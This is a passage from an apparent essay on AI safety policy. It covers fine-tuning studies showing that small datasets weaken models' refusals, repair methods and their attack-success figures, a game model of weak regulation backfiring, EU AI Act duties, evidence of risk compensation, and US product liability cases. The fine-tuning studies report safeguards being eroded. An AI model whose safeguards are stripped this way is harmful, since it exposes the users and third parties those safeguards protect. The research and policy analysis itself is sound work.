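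*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts as controllers for robots that look after patients. Seven of the medical models committed fewer safety violations, and the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The UltraMedical models consistently committed fewer violations than the models they came from. A hospital that ran only this test would conclude that the medical training had made the model safer, the opposite of what it would conclude from the test with medical questions alone. *SafeTune* (2026) notes similar inconsistencies in audits of published models and warns against relying on a single benchmark.

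Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, so their results apply more to firms that download a model than to firms that fine-tune a hosted model, which is still subject to the lab's filters.

### Preventing and repairing the damage

A firm can look for risky examples in its training data before fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores each example by how much it is likely to weaken the model's refusals, so the firm can drop the worst ones. The experiment with 100 examples suggests that dropping them reduces the damage but can't prevent it, since even the least risky examples did a lot of harm.

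Firms can also repair the model afterward. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable add-on that reduced the average success rate of attacks from about 40% to 28% across five model families, while accuracy on the firms' intended tasks stayed at about 90%. *NeST* reports a much larger drop in attack success, from 53.8% to 0.8%, by adjusting the parts of the model most involved in refusing. A model that refused everything would also score close to zero, so a firm using either method should check how often the repaired model refuses legitimate requests.

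A firm can't decide whether its model needs repair without knowing how the model has been changed. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organizations often download models that someone else has fine-tuned, with incomplete records of how it was done. These organizations may not repeat the original safety training, and have to choose between using the model, rejecting it and patching it.

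Testing properly also takes time and money. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, calls for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing under the settings a user could choose. Five rounds, four settings and three benchmarks would mean 60 test runs. A large software company could manage that, but a rental agency with no engineers would have to trust its supplier.

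### Why rules for specialists alone can backfire

The software firm might neglect this work because it expects the lab to make the model safe, and the lab might do less because it expects the firm to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this problem as a game between the lab, called the generalist, and a specialist company that adapts the lab's model for a particular use.

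A regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to split their revenue. Next, the lab builds the model and chooses its safety level, β₀. The specialist moves last and raises the level to β₁, which is how safe the finished product is. Either company can walk away, in which case neither earns anything. The regulator has no goal of its own in the game, and each company wants the highest profit:

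Lab's profit = δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

Here δ is the lab's share of revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs. The squared terms make each improvement more expensive than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the two companies split the revenue evenly, a specialist that adds x units of safety earns 0.5x from them and pays x². With no rules, it does best by adding 0.25. The lab knows that the specialist will add 0.25 whatever the lab does. The lab faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

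Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40 and requires nothing of the lab. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40. If the lab contributes nothing, the specialist has to reach 0.40 alone, and it will, because its profit of 0.04 is better than walking away. The lab then gets half of the 0.40 in revenue at no cost. That 0.20 is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing.

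| Minimum safety required | Lab adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Lab 0.25, specialist 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Lab 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Requiring the lab to contribute at least 0.25 to safety is enough to prevent the fall, because the lab can no longer leave all the work to the specialist. Stricter rules for both companies double the original safety level and make both richer. The companies couldn't achieve this by promising each other, because once the lab had contributed 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

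Only weak rules backfire. In this example, a specialist-only minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the lab would lose more revenue by stopping than it would save. A minimum above 0.50 raises safety, although the lab can then leave the specialist with no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They found the same pattern in simulations where companies also invest in performance.

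### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The fall from 0.50 to 0.40 assumes that the even split is fixed. If the companies set the split after learning of the rule, and aim for the highest combined profit, they will give the lab slightly under 40% of the revenue. At that share the lab has no reason to stop investing, so safety stays at 0.50. By the model's formulas, only minimums between about 0.44 and 0.50 would then reduce safety, by an eighth at most. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, which allows for this bargaining, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

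The model also assumes that specialists can add safety but never reduce it, which the fine-tuning experiments contradict. If fine-tuning destroys half of whatever the lab contributes, the lab has less reason to invest, and with an even split and no rules it contributes only 0.125. Half of that survives and the specialist adds 0.25, so the product's safety level is about 0.31. The specialist-only minimum of 0.40 would then make the product safer, although the lab would still stop investing and the specialist would have to provide all the safety.

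A further assumption is that safer products bring in more money. Landlords might not pay extra for an assistant that protects tenants from fraud, because the tenants bear the loss. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company would invest in it without rules, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment. A weak rule could therefore most plausibly backfire where customers value safety and the lab's safety work survives fine-tuning. A company buying a customer-service assistant may value safety because it would be embarrassed if the assistant insulted its customers.

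Even with these limits, the model gives a good reason not to regulate specialists alone. Williams and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion through different reasoning. They consider specialists too numerous and varied for one set of rules. They recommend guidance for both labs and specialists, rules requiring labs to reduce the risks from modification, and narrow duties for specialists who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

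### Who has which duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates labs and the businesses that build on their models, but few fine-tuners have a lab's duties. Labs must give documentation to companies that build their models into products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it covers the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, instructions for integrating it, and the kind of data used to train it. The Commission's list doesn't mention the results of the lab's own evaluations, which go into a separate file for regulators. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide either the documentation or the file unless the model poses "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Labs must also assess and reduce the risks of models in that category.

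A firm that modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version and take on some of these duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

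The property-software firm wouldn't come close to the threshold. Computing power is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so for the same model we can compare just the data. If the lab trained on 10 trillion word fragments and the firm trains three times on 5,000 letters of 400 fragments each, the firm uses 6 million fragments in all. It would need over 500,000 times as much data to reach the threshold. Yet 100 examples were enough to disrupt refusals in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, so computing power is a poor guide to whether a firm has weakened a model's safeguards.

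The European Commission chose this test to identify substantial changes without burdening every small firm, and acknowledged that few modifications would meet it at first. Firms whose modifications meet it usually have to document only their own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the firm takes on the full duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the lab couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change. When a firm fine-tunes a model on the lab's own service, the lab may count as the one modifying it, since the lab still controls the weights. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling in a dispute.

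The EU has separate rules for finished products. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that a business takes on the duties of a provider if it puts its own name on another company's AI system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use such as hiring. But the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that only one had appeared by October 2026.

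An assistant that writes rent letters probably isn't high-risk. The firm that trained it could weaken its refusals and sell it without ever finding out, unless a contract or liability law gives the firm a reason to check.

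## Whether people take less care when they feel protected

Safeguards may also do less good than expected because of risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take less care. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in drivers, because governments keep good records of crashes.

### From Peltzman to Wilde

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict later death rates, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. Actual rates were no lower than predicted, and he concluded that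 drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and nonfatal accidents became more common.

Peltzman's explanation was that driving fast saves time and can be fun, but it also raises the chance of injury. A seat belt reduces that risk, so people drive faster. The theory doesn't predict how much faster, as Vrolix (2006) points out in the review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. The extra speed could offset a tenth of the belt's safety benefit or all of it.

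The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, known as risk homeostasis, that people adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches the amount they are willing to accept. On this theory, better roads and brakes have no lasting effect on accidents unless people also become less willing to take risks. Supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply while drivers were nervous, and accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year.

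The theory that people adjust how careful they are to keep risk at a target level is hard to test. In *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, Masliah (2018) repeats road-safety researcher Rune Elvik's objection that supporters can treat a steady accident rate as confirmation and explain a falling one by saying that people's target changed. A fixed target is easier to rule out, since Americans were more than ten times as likely to die per mile traveled in 1921 as in 1988 (Science Serving Society, *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, 1991).

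The same chapter gives a simple formula for the whole range of possibilities:

Actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes their behavior

If f is 0, people behave as before. At −0.3, taking less care cancels 30% of the measure's safety gain. At −1 it cancels all of the gain, and below −1 the measure increases risk overall. The cancelled gain is K in the earlier accounting.

Seat belts reduce a front-seat occupant's chance of dying by about 40–50%, according to research that Vrolix summarizes. If the true figure is 45%, belted drivers would need to have 82% more crashes to face the same risk of dying as before (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82). Few drivers probably became that reckless. But a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes makes them worse off.

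### What seat belt laws did

Most early tests found some offsetting behavior, but Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that those tests relied on aggregate data. After Britain's 1983 seat belt law, casualties fell by 23% among car drivers, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists, but something other than the law could have caused the increases. Studies of American data also disagreed. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the safety devices' benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

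Cohen and Einav used a better design in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). American states adopted their laws in different years, so the two economists could compare states much as the OxyContin researchers did. They also had data on seat belt use in each state from 1983 to 1997.

Earlier studies that used such data did not account for people being more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. The laws raised use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 where they could only add a fine after stopping the driver for something else.

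If seat belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on these deaths, although they reproduced some of the earlier findings of harm when they left out their correction. Each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year.

They might have missed a small effect, but only a very large one would cancel the benefit. About 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died each year. If the laws prevented 8% of occupant deaths, they would save 2,800 occupants a year. If they also raised all other deaths by 14%, which is about the largest increase that an influential 1991 study found for any group, the extra 700 deaths would offset a quarter of that gain. The laws would still save many lives overall, but they would shift some of the risk to people outside the cars.

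Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) extended the data to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. The stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%, and most of the analyses found no effect on deaths among people outside the cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four analyses linked replacing a weaker law with a stricter one to more deaths among people outside the cars.

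### Better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a Munich trial that randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Some kinds of crashes became rarer and others more common, with no overall change. Vrolix adds that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, turned more sharply and strayed more within their lanes.

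Random assignment means the result can't be explained by reckless drivers choosing the better brakes. But the trial is weaker evidence than it first appears that riskier driving cancelled out the brakes' entire benefit. One engineer had predicted that the brakes would prevent 10–15% of severe crashes, and a trial needs roughly a thousand crashes in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. The additional crashes also seem to have been less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm may have fallen.

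Anti-lock brakes can shift risk even if drivers are as careful as before. In an American study that Vrolix describes, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The likely reason is that the cars behind had ordinary brakes and couldn't stop as quickly.

Racing drivers may come closer to fully offsetting safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers are paid to use any extra safety to go faster, which most commuters have much less reason to do.

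### Medicine caps and naloxone

People can also become less careful for reasons other than feeling safe. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi studied US rules requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin. He found that aspirin poisonings had not clearly fallen below their earlier trend, and that poisonings from other painkillers had risen. He called this a "lulling effect," in which the caps made parents less careful with medicines generally. But some parents probably left bottles open because the caps were a nuisance, which a better cap could fix. In 1996, however, Gregory Rodgers of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that child-resistant packaging had reduced young children's deaths from prescription pills by 45%.

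Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, has caused a similar dispute. In 2018 the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states that had expanded access to it at different times. They found that wider access led to more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, without reducing deaths. One of their explanations was that people used opioids more freely because an overdose was less likely to kill them. Another was that naloxone kept users alive who could then overdose again, in which case more emergency visits could be a sign that the drug was working.

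Daniel Rees and colleagues studied the same kind of laws and found about 10% fewer opioid deaths. Critics of Doleac and Mukherjee also objected that passing a law doesn't ensure that anyone gets naloxone, and that fentanyl was spreading at about the same time. The emergency visits are therefore poor evidence of recklessness, and the estimates for deaths depend on how well each study separates the effect of the laws from the effect of fentanyl.

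### When compensation is likely

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury researcher James Hedlund reviewed this literature and proposed that people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them physically or mentally, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. Masliah, who also uses these conditions, concludes that compensation tends to shrink safety gains but generally doesn't eliminate them.

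The driving evidence mostly fits. Drivers notice better brakes every time they stop, and can use them to drive faster. They don't notice steel beams inside the doors, and Science Serving Society found no case of drivers measurably responding to an invisible safety change. Seat belts are visible, but they make a crash less deadly without making it less likely, so drivers rarely experience the benefit.

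Painted crosswalks are an unusual case because the pedestrians who feel protected don't control the danger. A five-year American study found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians in painted crosswalks as in unpainted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. The pedestrians seem to have expected drivers to be more careful in painted crosswalks, but the drivers were not. The places with painted crosswalks may have differed in other ways, but a tenant who trusts the agency's portal could make the same mistake of counting on someone else to be careful.

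Feeling protected might even encourage risks unrelated to the protection. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told volunteers that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with helmets took more risks in a laboratory task where a helmet couldn't protect them. But a laboratory task is a poor guide to injuries. A meta-analysis cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found that helmets benefited cyclists, with limited evidence of any negative effect.

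### AI users

Most people never notice account monitoring or a filter that doesn't block them, so these safeguards shouldn't make them less careful. Refusals and safety labels are easier to notice, and people can misunderstand them. Someone who sees a chatbot refuse to explain how to make a poison might infer that its answers about medicine doses are also safe, although refusal training does little to make those answers accurate.

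Adaptive cruise control is a closer comparison with AI than brakes are, because it takes over a task from the driver and usually does it well. It keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the versions tested in the 1990s couldn't detect a stationary line of cars. In one simulator study, drivers using it reacted too late and hit such a line more often than drivers without it, even though the researchers had told them about this limit. In another, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. AI users who have seen a hundred correct answers may be just as slow to notice the first wrong one. They usually have more time to react than a driver does, but this helps only if they think to check the answer.

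People may also take the absence of a warning as good news. *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* raises this possibility for search engines that screen people's searches for signs of disease. Users who know about the screening might put off seeing a doctor because they expect the company to alert them if anything is wrong. This is conjecture, but it applies at least as well to a chatbot that often tells people to seek medical help. If someone describes symptoms and the chatbot doesn't mention a doctor, they may conclude that they don't need one.

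Warnings can make users more careful. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but," people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The experiment didn't test whether reassuring language has the opposite effect.

Privacy controls could also encourage people to reveal more. In experiments published in 2013, Laura Brandimarte and colleagues found that people disclosed more sensitive information when they had more control over its publication, even when strangers were more likely to see it. A user who trusts a chatbot's privacy settings might paste in a tenant's bank details. A lab could test this by showing a privacy or safety label to a random half of its users, then comparing how much the two groups disclose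 and how often they open an answer's sources.

### When a deployer relies on the lab

Deployers probably meet Hedlund's conditions more often than individual users do. The lab advertises its safeguards to them, checks cost them money, and often nobody would notice if they stopped checking. The game between a lab and a specialist company in the previous section leaves out this drop in care, because without rules the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the lab does. A real company might well do less if it thought the lab had already dealt with most of the danger.

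Even a small amount of compensation can cancel the benefit of a weak safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rental agency's phone calls catch 90 of every 100 fraudulent letters. The lab then adds a filter that catches 30% of fraudulent letters, including 30% of those the calls would miss. If the agency keeps phoning, seven letters get through instead of ten, but if it stops, 70 get through.

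If the agency skips only about one call in 20, it will lose the benefit of the lab's filter, and ten letters will get through again, as many as before. Belted drivers would need to have 82% more crashes to cancel the benefit of a seat belt, but a 5% lapse is enough here because the agency's own check is much stronger than the new safeguard.

One remedy follows from Hedlund's fourth condition. If the agency's software won't send a letter with new bank details until an employee has recorded a call, employees who feel safe can't simply skip the call. They could still record calls they never made, so the agency would have to check a few with the landlords. The lab could help by telling deployers what share of fraudulent letters its filter misses. An agency that knows the filter misses 70% of them has less reason to stop phoning than one that has only heard that the model is "safe."

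### When developers use safety to build stronger models

A lab can also compensate for better safeguards by developing or releasing a more powerful model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the trade-off as a race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

Performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

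Safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of not causing a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the spending is, while α and β determine how quickly more computing power improves safety and performance. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. When θ is high, safety is expensive for a developer that wants to compete, which AI researchers call a safety tax. θ can also be zero or negative, for example if customers won't buy a self-driving car unless it is safe. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance, and a disaster hurts all of them.

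Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. If a developer quadruples the computing power it uses for both performance and safety, its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double its odds of avoiding disaster, but doubling performance divides them by four, so the odds halve. A 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 82%. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, making computing power more expensive improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β, which is 1 in this example. They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win without neglecting safety.

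If a research breakthrough doubles A and nothing else changes, the odds of avoiding disaster double. But if the developer responds by raising performance by 41% without spending more on safety, the odds return to where they started (1.41² is about 2). Jensen and colleagues studied the price of computing power, not research breakthroughs, so their results don't show how much developers would raise performance in response to one. Competition gives developers a reason to make at least part of that 41% increase.

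Safeguards have already allowed Anthropic to release a more powerful model to the public. It had held back Mythos Preview for lack of safeguards, but released Fable 5 once it had filters. The filters made Fable 5 safer than it would have been without them, but whether they reduced risk overall depends partly on whether Anthropic would otherwise have released the model unfiltered or waited.

### The climb to Armageddon

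The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this worry further in *AI Safety*, subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?" They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a minor injury into a fatal one. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, on four premises:

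1. A serious AI safety failure will happen eventually.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The paper defines a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. It presents the argument as a puzzle for people who reject the conclusion, and considers three kinds of reply.

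Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than danger grows. The improvement may have to be large to justify safety measures. If an early failure is certain without safety measures and a late one would be ten times as bad, the measures reduce expected harm only if they keep the chance of the late failure below 10%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this is achievable, because safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators and gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but weaker reasons to be sure of one that kills 10,000 people.

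Holists object that the argument is based only on the first failure when it should be based on total harm. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. They accept the objection if the later attacks are certain, but reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Losing the village would mean fewer deaths on average if it lowered the chance of losing the town by more than about 7 percentage points.

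This reply raises a problem for their own argument. The town benefits because it adopts better safety measures, but in the AI case such measures supposedly make later failures worse. The benefit of an early AI disaster would be clearer if it led people to stop building more powerful systems.

The third reply is mitigation, or limiting the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation such as antiviral drugs, unless it encourages faster development. They also worry about mitigation that makes the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose, for example, that the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure certain to happen in year 5 does 25 units of damage. A failure equally likely in year 1 or year 9 has the same average date but does 41 units of damage on average.

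The third premise doesn't apply to every safeguard. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as locking a front door, which doesn't make burglars more powerful. The agency's phone calls belong in this group because they protect tenants without helping anyone build a stronger model. The premise is more plausible for filters that allow a lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back, or that attract investment by making AI look safe. Even in those cases, removing the filters from a model the public already uses would not undo the increase in power. Cappelen and colleagues suggest considering policies such as bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware, which would limit how powerful AI can become.

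## What product liability history shows

How careful labs and deployers are depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. For more than a century, American judges have decided who should pay for accidents with cars, power tools and factory machines. They gradually made manufacturers responsible for harm that users once bore, but they also developed rules that shift much of that responsibility back to buyers and users.

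### How manufacturers became responsible

In the 19th century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. Judges treated careful manufacture as a duty a company owed only to customers it had a contract with. Mislabeled poison was one of the few exceptions.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. One wheel had defective wooden spokes, and the car collapsed at eight miles an hour and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company without testing it, and argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, pointed out that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. It held that a manufacturer must take care if its product will probably be dangerous when badly made and people other than the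 buyer will use it without further tests. The supplier's good reputation didn't excuse Buick, because Buick was responsible for the finished car.

MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless. The California Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combination saw, drill and lathe, to make a chalice when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. Expert witnesses blamed inadequate screws. The court held that a manufacturer is liable when a defect in its product injures someone, however careful it was. This "strict liability" was meant to make manufacturers bear the cost instead of injured people "who are powerless to protect themselves." A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, the court added that strict liability covers defects regardless of their source, so a carmaker is also liable for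 defects in its suppliers' parts.

Even under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective. Since any design can hurt somebody, courts generally compare the danger with the burden of reducing it. This resembles weighing the harm a safeguard blocks (b) against the harm it does to legitimate users (D).

Carmakers still had a good defense in most crash cases because they could argue that the driver had caused the crash. Kroll and colleagues recall how Ralph Nader attacked this view in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), arguing that responsibility for crashes was spread across society and included the carmakers. In 1968, a federal appeals court considered the case of Erling Larsen, who was injured when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft of his Chevrolet Corvair into his head. Larsen claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had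 caused the crash. General Motors replied that it didn't intend its cars for collisions, an argument that another federal appeals court had accepted in 1966.

In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, called this view of a car's purpose "much too narrow and unrealistic." It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of cars would at some time be in an accident that injured or killed someone. General Motors had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in the crashes it knew would happen, though it didn't have to build a crash-proof car. The Fourth Circuit described two competing rules in 1974, but most courts eventually followed *Larsen*.

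### Guards that users removed

Manufacturers also have to plan for some kinds of misuse. People open paint cans with screwdrivers, so a screwdriver's shaft has to be strong enough for that. The harder cases involve customers who deliberately disable a safety feature.

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at a plastics factory for about three weeks when a molding machine crushed his hand. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate that kept hands out while the machine was running. But the factory had cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the gate so that it could mold beads onto a continuous nylon cord. Reed-Prentice knew about this. Its representatives had seen the same holes in the factory's other machines, and the company had written to complain about them while refusing to change the design.

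In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals overturned a jury verdict that had assigned the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, 40% of the liability for a worker's injury. The court held that the machine was safe when Reed-Prentice sold it, and that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a product "that is impossible to abuse," even if it can foresee the abuse. The court acknowledged that workers' compensation law often prevents injured workers from suing their employers, but didn't think this justified making the manufacturer pay.

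Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale to giving a loaded gun to a child. The factory had repeatedly asked for a machine that could do the job safely, and an expert had testified that either of two changes would have worked. One would have cost $200 and the other $400 to $500, on a machine priced at $28,000.

Later rulings narrowed the manufacturer's protection. Lopez v. Precision Papers, decided in 1986, involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The New York Court of Appeals let the claim proceed because a jury might find the forklift unsafe as sold. The guard was designed to come off, unlike the safety feature that the factory in Robinson's case had destroyed.

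A guard can also be defective because it doesn't last. A grape farmer's post-hole digger had a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield sometimes hit the ground and broke, and after about four years the farmer stopped reattaching it. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in it. A new shield would have cost $40. But the manufacturer had known from its own field tests that the shield sometimes hit the ground, and had never tested how much of this it could take. The jury put 65% of the liability on the manufacturer and distributor and 30% on the farmer, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014).

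Manufacturers may also have to warn people about missing guards, which costs much less than making a machine tamper-proof. Luis Liriano, another 17-year-old, had been in his job for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. His employer had removed the guard. Hobart, which made the grinder, knew that customers were removing guards but had put no warning on the machine against using it without one. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals decided that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn, even when the guard's removal defeats a claim about the design.

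Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered with an example about road signs. Drivers can see that a road is steep, but a sign can still help by telling them about a flatter route. Similarly, Liriano might have known that the grinder could hurt him without knowing that it was supposed to have a guard.

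The jury in Liriano's case held him one-third responsible and divided the rest between Hobart (5%) and his employer (95%). Hobart's share of the total was about 3%, which could still be enough to justify adding a warning sticker.

### Doctors, suppliers and gun makers

Drug companies can usually satisfy their duty to warn by informing the doctor, whom the law calls a "learned intermediary." The doctor knows the patient's history and decides whether to prescribe the drug. This works less well if the company also reaches patients directly, and in 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised to consumers. Courts trust employers less than they trust doctors. Liriano's case depended on whether the worker knew about the danger, even if the employer did.

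Parts suppliers also have a defense. In general, they are liable if the part itself is defective or if they played a substantial role in building it into a dangerous product, but not merely because someone else used a sound part badly. The court in MacPherson left open whether the wheel's manufacturer could also be liable.

The opposite problem arises when a customer adds a dangerous part. Several companies sold the US Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly. They delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two veterans developed cancer. Their families apparently believed they couldn't sue the Navy, and the asbestos manufacturers were bankrupt, so the families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn.

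In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part it didn't supply if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realize this. The court rejected a broader rule that would have required warnings about any dangerous part a manufacturer could foresee a customer adding. Equipment can work with countless other products, and users might ignore the warnings if there were so many. The court also rejected a narrower rule under which a manufacturer would never have to warn about parts it didn't supply, even if its product was useless without them. The ruling applies only to maritime law, where courts have traditionally given sailors extra protection.

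Three justices dissented. Justice Gorsuch wrote that someone who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about knives, but not about undercooked meat. The majority answered that the company making the finished equipment often understands the combined danger better than the company supplying a part.

Congress has given gun makers much stronger protection. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products, even when those crimes are predictable. Even if a gun has a design defect, the Act treats a deliberate criminal shooting as the sole cause of the injury. Its exceptions include sellers who supply a gun to someone they should know is likely to misuse it, and companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School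 relied on the marketing exception and won a $73 million settlement in 2022 over the rifle maker Remington's advertising. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit by Mexico that accused gun makers of helping traffickers.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) reports that nuclear operators remain liable for harm other people cause if the operators' security was inadequate. However, US law caps what the nuclear industry has to pay for an accident, and the paper points out that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident can do.

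### Why both sides need a reason to take care

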